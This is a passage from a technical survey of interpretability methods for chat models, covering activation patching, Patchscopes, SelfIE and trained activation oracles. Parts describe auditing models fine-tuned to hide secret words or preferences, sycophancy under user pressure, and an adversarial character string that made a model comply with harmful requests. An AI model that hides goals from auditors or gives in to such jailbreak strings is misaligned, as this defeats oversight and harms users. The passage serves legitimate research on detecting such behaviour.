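These checks rule out specific errors, but the hybrids are still unnatural, as Zhou acknowledges. OpenMath2 is better evidence against the general objection. If mixing checkpoints always favoured parts from the same model, its late layers would also have done worse on the base model's state, but they didn't. Two other models, one trained on code and one on biomedical text, had interactions near zero on general prompts, although their training may have changed them less than full post-training would.

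In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models to test whether patches between prompts rely on hidden pathways. The planted pathways were inactive on all normal test prompts, and switching them off revealed which successful interventions had depended on them. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from natural ones didn't identify these cases. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model.

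A test on later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen limited each of these neurons to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then checked how much of the patch's effect remained. This identified most false successes when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

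In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, with a method that searched for an effective direction after excluding the parts of the activation that normally carry the information. Copying a complete activation involves no such search, so it is less likely to work through an unnatural route. These results are reassuring for ordinary patches between prompts but are weaker evidence about hybrids of two checkpoints, which Liu and Chen didn't test.

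Some controls can directly measure the disturbance caused by combining checkpoints. Dalton patched activations between a fine-tuned checkpoint and the final one to change a carried digit in an addition. As a control, Dalton transferred the activation for the same addition between the checkpoints and subtracted its effect from that of the changed digit. Laubrock repeated the layer exchange on statements that both checkpoints judged alike, where a harmless exchange should change little. In Laubrock's measure, a transfer above 100% or below 0% shows that the hybrid model behaves like neither of the original checkpoints.

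The analyst should also read the patched model's outputs, because the model may lose a skill only because it has broken down. When Loos and Eberle patched the original model's stored states into models fine-tuned for semantic parsing, 17% to 41% of the outputs fell into repetition loops.

### How far wording changes the circuit

Even within one model and format, a patching result may hold only for the wording that produced it. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, without patching. Their prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should continue with "Mary". They varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings.

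In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups according to the order of the names, and the surface wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. One important head in GPT-2 served both name orders but received very different signals for each. It relied on a signal for the second item in a pair when the correct name came second, and on more general cues to parallel structure when the correct name came first.

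Patching a whole head would show that it matters in both cases but would miss the change in its input. Finding the same heads in plain text and in a chat template therefore doesn't prove they receive the same information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues studied small base models without templates, so the size of this effect in chat models is unknown.

The sycophancy experiments give some idea of how much the choice of heads depends on wording. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8 of the 10 strongest early heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming its letter, or gave the opinion in a second turn. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to 4 of 10, and the correlation between the heads' effects was 0.27 instead of 0.73 to 0.86. Some of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's first answer instead of promoting another one. An analyst making a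 general claim about sycophancy should therefore repeat the patching with several kinds of pressure and report how many heads recur.

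## Writing a Patchscope prompt for a chat model

In a Patchscope, the analyst can insert an activation into any prompt that might lead a model to describe it. Activation patching allows less choice because it compares two similar prompts, both largely determined by the task. With a chat model, the analyst also chooses the turns, the roles and the first words of the reply. Researchers have tested few of these choices separately, but there is reasonable evidence on where and how strongly to insert the activation.

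### The definition

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, identify the activation by four things: a source prompt $S$, a position $i$, a model $M$ and a layer $\ell$. Five more define the Patchscope: a target prompt $T$, a position $i^*$, a mapping $f$, a model $M^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run $M$ on the source prompt and store the activation $h_i^{\ell}$.
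2. Apply $f$, which may leave the activation unchanged or adapt it to another layer or model.
3. Run $M^*$ on the target prompt up to layer $\ell^*$.
4. Replace the activation at the placeholder, then run the remaining layers and let the model write:

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

$M^*$ is the interpreter, and it is often the same model as $M$.

The logit lens is a Patchscope in which the interpreter is the same model, $f$ is the identity and $\ell^*$ is the last layer. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after that layer, with no further attention, so the other tokens of the target prompt can't affect the reading. The tuned lens is the same except that $f$ is a learned affine map. If the analyst inserts the activation at an earlier layer, the remaining layers combine it with the rest of the target prompt, and the output can be a whole sentence.

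No more information from the source prompt can enter after the insertion, but the interpreter can still add its own knowledge. Suppose the activation comes from "States" in "United States" and the target prompt is "The largest city in x". If the model writes "New York City", the activation must have identified the country, but the later layers could have retrieved the city from the weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the interpreter can decode the information from the activation with the help of the later layers.

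### Target prompts that continue text

The best-known target prompt is "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) explain in the Google Research article *Patchscopes* that the examples set up a pattern of repetition, so the model should repeat whatever stands at the question mark. Their source text describes Patchscopes as robust and continues with "It helps interpret". When they inserted the activation of "It" from the fourth layer at the question mark, the model wrote "Patchscopes", so by that layer the activation already carried what the pronoun refers to.

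A second prompt elicits descriptions in the same indirect way. It lists "Syria: Country in the Middle East", "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and a similar entry for Samsung, then ends with "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" at the "x". With activations from layers 1 and 2, Vicuna 13B described a country in the United Kingdom. With those from layers 4 and 5 it gave royal titles, and with those from layer 6 it identified Diana.

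The table lists the main experiments in the original paper. Vicuna is a chat model, and the others are base models.

| Target prompt | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Token repetition | Llama 2 13B, GPT-J 6B, Pythia 12B, Vicuna 13B | from layer 10, found the model's final top token more often than the logit lens or a tuned lens |
| Entity description | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Pythia 6.9B and 12B | in Vicuna, similarity to Wikipedia's description rose over the first five layers, then slowly fell |
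| Unfinished phrase, such as "The largest city in x" | GPT-J 6B | more accurate than a linear probe on 6 of 12 tasks, less accurate on one |
| Second half of a two-step question | Vicuna 13B | 50% correct on questions where ordinary prompting gave 20% |

The first Patchscopes experiments therefore included a chat model, but it received the same kind of text to continue as the base models did. The paper shows no chat template around these prompts, so we can't tell from the results how well the prompts work inside the model's native template.

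Some of the comparisons also give the Patchscope an advantage. The tuned lens in the first row was a linear regression onto the final activations, while Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to match the model's predictions. The third row counts the Patchscope as correct if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens for any target layer, but scores the probe on a single prediction. The fourth row counts a success at any pair of source and target layers and covers only 46 questions. The results show that a useful setting often exists, but an analyst who doesn't know the answers would still have to find it.

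The exact words in the repetition prompt don't seem to matter much. On Llama 2, five random sets of example tokens gave similar results, but a prompt of padding with no examples generally did worse.

The paper left instruction-style prompts to future work, but the conference slides by Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues show a few open-ended prompts on Vicuna 13B. The researchers took a layer-3 activation from the name "Cape Town" and inserted it at layer 0. "Tell me a story about X" produced a story about a girl named Nandi who lives in Cape Town. "Generally, the weather in X" produced mild winters and warm summers, which would fit many cities. "The latitude and longitude of X" produced the right country but coordinates about 600 kilometres north of the city. The three outputs are equally fluent, but only the story clearly identifies the city. Only the first prompt is a request, and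 again the slides show no template markers.

Few-shot prompts suit base models because the model only has to continue a pattern. If the prompt is in a user's turn, a chat model has to reply to the pattern instead, and it may start by commenting on the odd list. The placeholder question mark is also no longer the last token. To keep the pattern inside a chat template, an analyst can put it in the prefill, where the placeholder is still the last token. None of the works discussed here tests this.

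### Two designs in chat format

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a conversation as the prompt, in which the user's message consists of placeholders and the reply begins with a promise to summarise that message. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), the user instead asks what a placeholder means.

| | SelfIE | Pepper and colleagues |
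|---|---|---|
| User's turn | five placeholders | What is the meaning of "[placeholder]"? |
| Start of the reply | Sure, I'll summarize your message: | The meaning of "[placeholder]" is " |
| System message | none shown | none |
| Insertion layer | 3 | 0, the token embeddings |
| Inserted vector | the activation itself | the activation after scaling, with or without a learned vector added |
| Main model | Llama-2-70B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |

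The second design uses a meaningless reserved token as its placeholder and leaves a quotation mark open so that the model can close it after one definition. The token occurs twice in the prompt, but the paper describes only one placeholder position. Anyone who copies the design should decide whether to patch both occurrences and report the choice.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao tested SelfIE on descriptions of events in a simple text game. They took the activation at the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between two possible states of that object, such as open or closed. The model answered correctly 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the source layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right state, so one that named both states would have counted.

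The 7B model did not follow the instruction to choose one of the two states in 27% of its answers, compared with 18% for the 13B model and 4% for the 70B model. When the researchers left these answers out, all three sizes were about equally accurate. A Patchscope can therefore give a poor result because the interpreter failed to follow the prompt, even if the information was in the activation.

Pepper and colleagues measured how much it helps to train the mapping. Their untrained version multiplies the activation by a number, $f(h) = \alpha h$. The trained version also adds a learned vector, $f(h) = \alpha h + b$. The language model stays unchanged, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training involves learning 4,097 numbers from vectors whose meaning is already known.

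| Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of "Tell me about …", first guess among about 50,000 | 1.3% | 79.4% |
| Texts written from the description that activate the feature, 8B model | 36.4% | 59.2% |
| The same, 70B model | 48.1% | 66.8% |
| Two-step questions whose unspoken middle step appears in some description | 56.4% | 91.0% |

The topic test uses the activation at the generation boundary, minus the average over all topics. The untrained version almost always fails this test, even though untrained Patchscopes did well on the names of people and countries. The cause is unclear because the two experiments used different models, layers and target prompts, but success on the last token of a name evidently doesn't guarantee success at the boundary. Replacing the single number $\alpha$ with a full matrix raised the topic score to 93.7%, but this more flexible mapping did much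 worse than the simpler one on the directions of sparse-autoencoder features.

For those features, Pepper and colleagues had the model write short conversations from each description, then checked whether the conversations activated the feature. On the 8B model, the trained version scored higher than the labels it was trained on, which scored 50.8%. This may be because training averages over thousands of noisy labels, much as a fitted line can be more accurate than the individual points.

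The last row needs more caution. In one example, the model completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens" without mentioning Plato, the middle step. The experiment produced about 6,400 descriptions for each question (ten samples at each of 20 positions in 32 layers) and counted a success if even one named the middle step. On questions where both versions succeeded, only 0.38% of the untrained version's descriptions and 4.26% of the trained version's named it. Training made the right description about eleven times as common, but an analyst who samples a few descriptions will usually miss it.

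The learned vector $b$ accounts for about 85% of the improvement in held-out loss over the untrained version. It is the same for every activation, so it can't carry information about any particular one. Part of its benefit must come from making the interpreter write in the style of the training labels, and this bias matters when testing where a description came from.

### Choosing the template, the turn and the opening words

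The analyst first has to decide whether to use the chat template for the source prompt, the target prompt, both or neither. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used plain text for both prompts, while SelfIE used a template for both, as did Pepper and colleagues. None of them compared the options, so their results can't show which is better.

As with the other methods, the research question should determine the source prompt's format, because that format changes the activation. The target prompt's format changes only the interpreter model's task, so an analyst can compare formats by inserting one stored activation with known content, such as a country's name, into both a plain and a templated target prompt. If the name is recovered with only one prompt, the other format is a poor choice for this interpreter.

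When the target prompt makes a request, the chat template is a sensible default because a chat model learned to answer requests in that format. The repetition prompt is better as plain text, at least until the prefilled version has passed the same test.

The choice of system message has also not been tested directly. Pepper and colleagues left it out and warn that models other than Llama may depend more on having one. A default message added by the template could influence an open description, so it should be the same for every activation.

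The placeholder can go in the user's turn, in a prefilled assistant turn or in both, but no study has compared these options directly. In the user's turn, the activation replaces part of the user's message, and several template tokens separate it from the model's description. In the prefill, it appears among the model's own words, just before the description. The interactive article *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) recommends late target positions. This slightly favours the prefill, although the advice comes from prompts without a chat template.

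Both designs prefill the start of the reply, but neither paper reports results without the prefill. The smaller SelfIE models' failures show why some control over the form of the answer is useful. A prefill can prevent a refusal or a request for clarification, but it also commits the model to an answer. After "The meaning of … is", the model has to name a meaning even if the activation contains nothing it can put into words. "I'll summarize your message" implies that there was a message, so a phrase such as "the user wants" in the description may come from this opening rather than from the activation.

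SelfIE fills five placeholders with copies of the same activation, and nobody seems to have tested whether five is better than one. The copies add no information, but they put the activation at more positions in the prompt, which may work like a stronger insertion. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained interpreters on different activations, taken from five neighbouring layers, and got better results than with one layer. This supports giving a trained interpreter more information, but it is only weak evidence about whether repeating one vector helps an untrained model.

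### Choosing the insertion layer and strength

The evidence on insertion layers is more direct. Chen, Vondrick and Mao varied the insertion layer in the text-game test on their 70B model and generally got better accuracy below layer 20. Ghandeharioun and colleagues extracted attributes from GPT-J most reliably when the source and target were both early to middle layers. For the two-step questions on Vicuna 13B, target layers 6 to 16 worked best. An activation inserted very late has few layers left in which to influence the words that follow.

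Late insertion also causes what Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination. If the analyst inserts an activation at layer 10, the placeholder keeps its own activations in the layers below, and later tokens can still attend to them. With activations from "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B described a pasta, then the hotels, then the person as the layer increased. From layer 7 onwards, it described "x" itself as a placeholder or variable. The experiment used the same layer for source and target, so part of the change could also come from the source activation.

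In a few-shot prompt that ends with the placeholder, contamination can't affect the first output token, because the model computes that token from the patched position. In most chat prompts, the tokens that close the user's turn, open the reply and start the description come after the placeholder and can attend to its old activations, so contamination can affect even the first output token. Inserting early therefore matters more in a chat prompt, and inserting at layer 0 avoids the problem, because there are no earlier layers.

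Layer 0 also has a disadvantage, because an activation from the middle of a model can look different from the token embeddings that the first layer normally receives. Bauer and colleagues got better results inserting after the second layer and suggest this mismatch as a reason. They point out that the residual stream changes direction sharply at the start of the model and is more stable afterwards. Hussein and colleagues suggest starting with the same source and target layer, and trying an earlier target layer for open descriptions. For a chat prompt, it seems reasonable to compare layer 0, an early layer such as 2 or 3, and the source layer as targets, using activations with known content.

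The analyst can either replace the placeholder's activation or add to it. In norm-matched addition, the added vector has a length set by the activation already there:

$$\bar h \leftarrow \bar h + c\,\lVert \bar h\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

With $c = 1$, the inserted activation and the placeholder's own activation have equal length. This removes differences in activation size between layers, but it leaves the placeholder's content in the sum. Bauer and colleagues report that every Qwen3-8B run that replaced the token embedding did significantly worse than adding the activation after the second layer. They didn't run a formal ablation, and the runs they compared differed in layer as well as operation. They also trained their interpreters on the inserted activations. Their result is a reason to try addition with an untrained Patchscope, but it may not bring the same gain.

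The strength of the insertion deserves at least as much attention. Bauer and colleagues found that a stronger insertion barely changed the overall score but raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. For untrained replacement, the best strength differs between activations, and the wrong strength doesn't produce obviously nonsensical output. Pepper and colleagues show this with a feature that responds to code for handling events such as mouse clicks.

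| Strength | Untrained description (shortened) | Share of texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
| 2 | a device that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| 3 | a formal meeting or gathering | 3% |

The trained version described event-handling code at all three strengths and scored 98% to 100%. The researchers chose this example because it is striking, so it exaggerates the typical difference. But it shows why one fluent description at one strength is weak evidence, since the untrained version's three answers have almost nothing in common and only the middle one is close.

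An analyst should choose the strength using activations whose content is known and then keep it fixed, or report the descriptions at every strength. Picking the description that sounds most convincing for each new activation would favour what the analyst already expected.

### One activation in two target prompts

Suppose a user asks a chat model "What is the capital of France?" using the model's native chat template, and an analyst stores the middle-layer activation at "France". The outputs in this table are invented.

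| Target prompt | Output |
|---|---|
| cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ? (plain text) | France |
| SelfIE's prompt (chat template) | You would like to know the capital of France, a country famous for its food and wine. |

The first output supports only the conclusion that the activation identifies France clearly enough for this interpreter to name it. It doesn't show that the model uses this information in its answer, or that the activation contains nothing else, since a single token can express little more. If the output had been "Paris", the answer to the question might already have been present in the activation, because the repetition prompt doesn't ask for a capital. With the target prompt "The capital of x is", the same output would show only that the activation identifies France.

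The second output seems to reveal more, but some parts of it are better supported than others. "France" agrees with the repetition prompt's output. The food and wine probably come from what the interpreter knows about France. "You would like to know" fits the promise to summarise a message and would suit almost any activation. The activation could contain "capital", since "France" comes after "What is the capital of" in the source prompt, but the interpreter could also have supplied the word because people often ask for the capital of a country. If an activation from "What is the population of France?" produced a summary about population, the mention of the capital here would be much better evidence that the activation contains it.

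SelfIE includes a score meant to separate such parts. For each word $t_k$ of the description, it compares the word's probability with and without the inserted activation, keeping the target prompt and the earlier words the same:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_k) = P(t_k \mid T, t_{<k}, h) - P(t_k \mid T, t_{<k})$$

In the invented summary, "wine" would probably score low because it is likely after "famous for its food and" whatever the activation. But a relevant word can also score low. If the activation represents Mount Everest, it may cause the model to write "Mount", after which "Everest" is likely even without the activation. The score would then be high for "Mount" but low for "Everest".

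A fluent description can invite too much interpretation, as an example from Chen, Vondrick and Mao shows. They applied SelfIE to a harmful request with an added string of characters that made the model comply. Descriptions from early layers mentioned urgency, and those from later layers mentioned a user in crisis. They conclude that the exclamation marks in the string created a sense of urgency, and that the model complied to avoid the user's aggression. The descriptions are a good source of hypotheses, but this explanation combines several hypotheses into a story about motives. A simple test would be to remove the exclamation marks and see whether the mentions of urgency and crisis disappear along with the compliance.

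The same paper reports a better-supported result. The researchers trained layer 15 on one harmful question, penalising activations that SelfIE described as harmful. The added string's success rate on 388 other harmful requests then fell from 89% to 4%. This suggests that the descriptions track something relevant to harmful answers. It doesn't confirm the account of the user's crisis, because the training depended only on whether each description was judged harmful.

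### Decoding the difference between two checkpoints

A Patchscope can also decode the difference between two models' activations. This might show what post-training added, without the content that both models share. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) developed a version called the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They wanted to find out what a model had learned in fine-tuning without seeing the training data.

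They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned one and averaged over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{original}}_{j,n}\right)$$

They then multiplied $\bar\delta_j$ by a strength $\lambda$, inserted it at the question mark of a token-repetition prompt and recorded the most likely next tokens. They used another language model to choose $\lambda$, and combined the results of several prompts. As further evidence, they added $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, and read its responses.

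The study covered 33 models narrowly trained on material such as false facts about baking, bad financial advice or a secret word. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the kind of training. For a model with a hidden preference for cats, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". But the arrow from the prompt had 95% of the probability and "cat" ranked fifth, so looking only at the top token would have missed the preference. Even the repetition prompt can therefore rank a token from its own format first.

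An AI agent based on GPT-5 used the tokens and the steered answers to guess what each model was trained to do. After five exchanges with the models, it got at least the broad subject right for 91% of them. Without the tokens and steered answers, it got 39% right, even with 50 exchanges. Because the agent used both sources together, its success doesn't measure the Patchscope alone.

The method is less promising for ordinary post-training, because the researchers found minimal or no traces of broad chat tuning. When the agent compared a base model with a chat model that had also learned false facts, it did about as well as when it compared the two chat versions, although the traces were weaker. The narrow training was evidently still detectable among all the changes from chat tuning.

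The averaging probably explains this. When every training example has the same subject, training can shift activations in one constant direction, which remains in the average. Chat tuning covers many subjects and tasks, so its changes vary with the text and may cancel out. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data substantially reduced the traces, which fits this explanation. So an empty result for a chat model doesn't mean that post-training changed little.

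The web texts also contained no chat template. In the crosscoder study of Gemma 2 2B, many chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, and the Activation Difference Lens can't show changes at those tokens if the input text doesn't include them. An analyst could instead run both models on many different chats and average the activation difference separately at each closing template token. A base model may not handle the template properly, so it would be safer to start with two post-trained checkpoints that use the same template.

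## Testing whether the description came from the activation

An interpreter can write a convincing description that depends little on the activation it received. It can also write a correct description that contains only information already in the source text. An analyst has to test for both problems before reporting a description as a finding about a chat model. Most of the tests need only a few extra runs.

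### Three ways a description can mislead

The interpreter may add details that are usually true but that the activation doesn't encode. For example, if an activation identifies broccoli, the interpreter may add "green" even if the activation encodes no colour or a different one.

The interpreter may also reconstruct the source text and base its description on that text. Suppose the source prompt ends with "17 × 4 =". If the last activation contains information about both numbers, the interpreter can recover them and multiply them itself. It would then write "68" even if the source model hadn't computed the product yet. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion, and it is hard to notice because the description is correct.

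The target prompt can also suggest an answer. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" presupposes a reason, so the interpreter is likely to supply one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes interpreters trained to answer such questions. For a request about bypassing electronic locks, one interpreter invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

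### The purple broccoli experiment

In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often general associations override the context. Their source prompt was "Here is a purple broccoli". They inserted the activation from "broccoli" at the "x" in "The color of x is green or purple?" and counted the answer as faithful if it was "purple".

They built 1,146 such items from the names of everyday objects. They paired each object with the two colours that appear with it most often in a large text collection, and always used the less common one in the source prompt. Because models tend to favour the first option in a list, the researchers asked every question with the colours in both orders. They called an item biased if a model, without context, chose the more common colour in both orders. Between 166 and 516 items were biased, depending on the model.

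Across four instruction-tuned models, faithfulness was 11.84% to 28.47% lower on biased items than on the others, with an average drop of 18.84%. The table shows how often each model gave the colour from the source prompt on biased items, with and without a correction explained below. The second version of the target prompt replaced the two options with a few examples.

| Model | Options named | Corrected | Options not named | Corrected |
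|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37% | 49% | 5% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 39% | 72% | 14% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23% | 56% | 11% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48% | 73% | 18% | 69% |

Choosing at random between the two named options would give 50%, so all four uncorrected models did worse than guessing.

However, the experiment treats the source sentence as an accurate description of the activation. The activation at "broccoli" may represent green more strongly than purple, because the source model has the same associations as the interpreter. "Green" would then be a fair description of the activation, though a poor one of the sentence. Gong and colleagues trained a colour probe to help choose a layer. Applying such a probe to each item would show how many "green" answers came from activations in which purple was clearly readable.

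### Subtracting the interpreter's associations

The correction compares two runs. In one, the interpreter reads the target prompt $T$ with the activation inserted. In the other, it reads a prompt $T^*$ in which the word "broccoli" replaces the "x" and nothing is inserted, so the answer depends only on general associations. For each possible next token $y$, the corrected logit is

$$(1+\alpha)\,l(y \mid T) - \alpha\,l(y \mid T^*),$$

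where $l$ is the ordinary logit and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The table works this out for invented logits with $\alpha = 1$.

| | green | purple | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "broccoli", no insertion | 4.0 | 1.0 | green |
| Activation from "purple broccoli" | 3.0 | 2.5 | green |
| Corrected | 2 × 3.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0 | purple |

If only "green" and "purple" are considered, the correction raises the probability of "purple" from 0.38 to 0.88. The activation had already reduced the lead of "green" from 3.0 to 0.5, and the correction amplifies this change.

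The same arithmetic can produce "purple" when the source prompt contains no colour. Suppose the activation comes from "Here is a broccoli" and gives 3.0 for green and 2.0 for purple, perhaps because an inserted vector triggers the association less strongly than the written word does. The correction changes these logits to 2.0 and 3.0, so the answer is again "purple". Gong and colleagues couldn't detect this error because the less common answer was correct in every item in their test of the correction, so a method that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. Anyone who uses the correction should also try it on "Here is a green broccoli" and on the sentence without a colour.

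All four models are instruction-tuned, but the paper prints its prompts as bare text and mentions no chat template, so its results may not hold in the models' native templates. A model may not answer a plain-text question, and a reply that names neither colour counts as a failure. Associations such as broccoli being green come from pretraining and should persist in any format, but the size of the effect may change. Comparing plain and templated target prompts, as described earlier, would measure any change.

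### Control runs

Suppose an analyst takes the activation at the generation boundary of a chat, and the interpreter describes it as "a worried parent asking about a child's fever". The following controls show which parts of this description depend on the activation.

The simplest control is to run the target prompt without inserting an activation, keeping the template, system message and prefill the same. If the interpreter still produces "a worried person asking for help" in this run, then "worried" and "asking" can be explained without the activation. When the description concerns a named thing, a second run with its name in place of the placeholder measures what the interpreter already associates with that name, as in the broccoli correction. SelfIE's relevancy score compares the results with and without insertion word by word.

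Next, the analyst replaces the original activation with a control and checks whether the description changes. A random vector of the same length is easy to make, but it resembles no natural activation and may produce nonsense, so almost any description would pass the test. An activation from an unrelated chat, taken at the same template token and layer, is a better control. If the original activation yields "a worried parent" and one from a chat about tax returns does too, the phrase doesn't describe the original activation. With many chats, the analyst can ask a judge to match shuffled descriptions to their sources and compare the judge's score with chance.

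A stricter control keeps the tokens the same and changes only what comes before them. In their benchmark for trained interpreters, Bauer and colleagues take activations from identical tokens in different contexts and check whether the interpreter's answers differ in meaning. Chat templates make this test easy because the closing tokens are the same in every conversation. For example, the analyst can compare a chat about a child's fever with one about a dog's fever. If the description changes accordingly, the interpreter is using more than the identity of the template token.

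Even then, the interpreter may have reconstructed the earlier text. To check, the analyst can give another copy of the model the source text and ask it the same question. If that copy does equally well, the description gives no reason to think that the activation contains more than the text. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the text instead of the activations and got similar performance, although they don't regard this as strong evidence. Karvonen and colleagues describe an informal test in which a model got three of fourteen details about a film wrong. Their interpreter identified two of the three errors, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

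The analyst should then reword the target prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their question-answering interpreters' scores by 10% in either direction. An instruction to ignore background knowledge does not replace this test. When Gong and colleagues added such an instruction to their questions about gender, faithfulness rose from 0% to 50% on Llama-3-8B but fell from 35% to 2% on Qwen3-4B. The rise to 50% may not be an improvement, since a model that always picked the first option would also score 50% when every question appears in both orders.

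Yes-or-no questions need particular care because interpreters based on Qwen often answer "No" to all of them. On a sycophancy test, Bauer and colleagues measured 50% accuracy, which is chance, but an AUROC of 0.83 when they compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". The activations had influenced the interpreter even though its written answers barely varied.

Repeated sampling can remove some invented details. In a task where the interpreter had to find a secret word, 46.6% of single answers were right. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. The method works when errors vary from one sample to the next. It wouldn't help with the broccoli example, because an interpreter that strongly associates broccoli with green could write "green" all ten times.

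### Agreement with another method

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Patchscopes with the logit lens while studying when models settle on an answer during written reasoning. They counted the model as settled at the end of a reasoning step if the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. Patchscopes agreed with the lens on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer.

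In nearly all of the remaining quarter of steps, only Patchscopes found the answer. The lens alone found it on 0.0% of steps at middle depth and 1.5% at the final layer, so Patchscopes alone must have found it on about 24% at both depths. The researchers conclude that the lens is conservative. That may be right, since a Patchscope can use later layers to bring out information that the lens misses. But the same pattern would appear if the interpreter guessed the answer from a partly reconstructed problem.

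A single agreement rate also doesn't show how often either method found the answer. At middle depth, if the lens had found the answer on 5% of steps, Patchscopes would have found it on 29.4%, and the lens would have found it on only about one in six of those steps. If the lens had found it on 50% of steps, it would have found it on about two in three of the steps where Patchscopes did. Agreement is 75.6% in both cases. An analyst should report all four counts: both methods, neither, and each one alone.

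Agreement between methods is more convincing when they don't share weaknesses, but the logit lens and a Patchscope both read the same activation through the same model's output matrix. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) separates writing a description from assessing it. The model first proposes phrases such as "black hole", using the source text and the words that a lens ranks highly. The method then builds a vector for each phrase in a neutral prompt and scores the phrase by that vector's similarity to the original activation, regardless of how likely the model was to write the phrase.

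This separation matters because the text alone is a strong clue. Given the source text and the correct first word piece, the models completed the intended phrase in 89.9% of cases. When the researchers made sure the right phrase was among the candidates, the score placed it in the top ten at at least one of the middle layers for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. Otherwise, the range was 23% to 62%, mostly because the model often failed to propose the phrase. An analyst could use the same kind of scoring to check a Patchscope's description against the activation.

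Evidence from outside the activations is better still. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The descriptions had led to a hypothesis that the researchers could check in the training data, without using a model to interpret activations.

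### Interpreters trained to answer questions

Training makes an interpreter better at following the target prompt and at reading inserted vectors, but it also teaches it what descriptions usually look like. The best-known trained interpreters are the Activation Oracles of Karvonen and colleagues. Their paper calls the source prompt the "target prompt" and the prompt that contains the question the "oracle prompt", which can confuse readers of the Patchscopes literature.

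Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads. Training used about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 examples in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the tokens whose activations it receives
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- 64,000 questions about an assistant's instructions or manner, such as its tone

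More than half of the training therefore rewards recovering or continuing the surrounding text. This improved performance on most tasks, but it also makes an oracle good at reconstructing text. Only tests in which the text doesn't contain the answer can show that an oracle extracts more than the text from an activation.

In several of the paper's main tests, the researchers applied the oracles, without further training, to models that they or others had fine-tuned to hold hidden information.

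| Test | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word that the model hints at (Taboo) | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads model internals |
| Encoded instruction in the prompt | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method of that kind |
| Facts about invented people (PersonaQA), open models | about 14% | about 5% for the untrained interpreter |
| Subject of harmful fine-tuning, scored from 1 to 5 | about 2 | about 2 for the Activation Difference Lens |

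On three of the paper's four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative, and the alternatives included methods that only prompt the model. The Taboo result is good evidence that the oracle wasn't just reconstructing the prompt, because the secret word isn't in the prompt and the oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models. The encoded instruction is weaker evidence because it appears in the prompt in a common code, so an oracle could in principle reconstruct the coded text and decode it.

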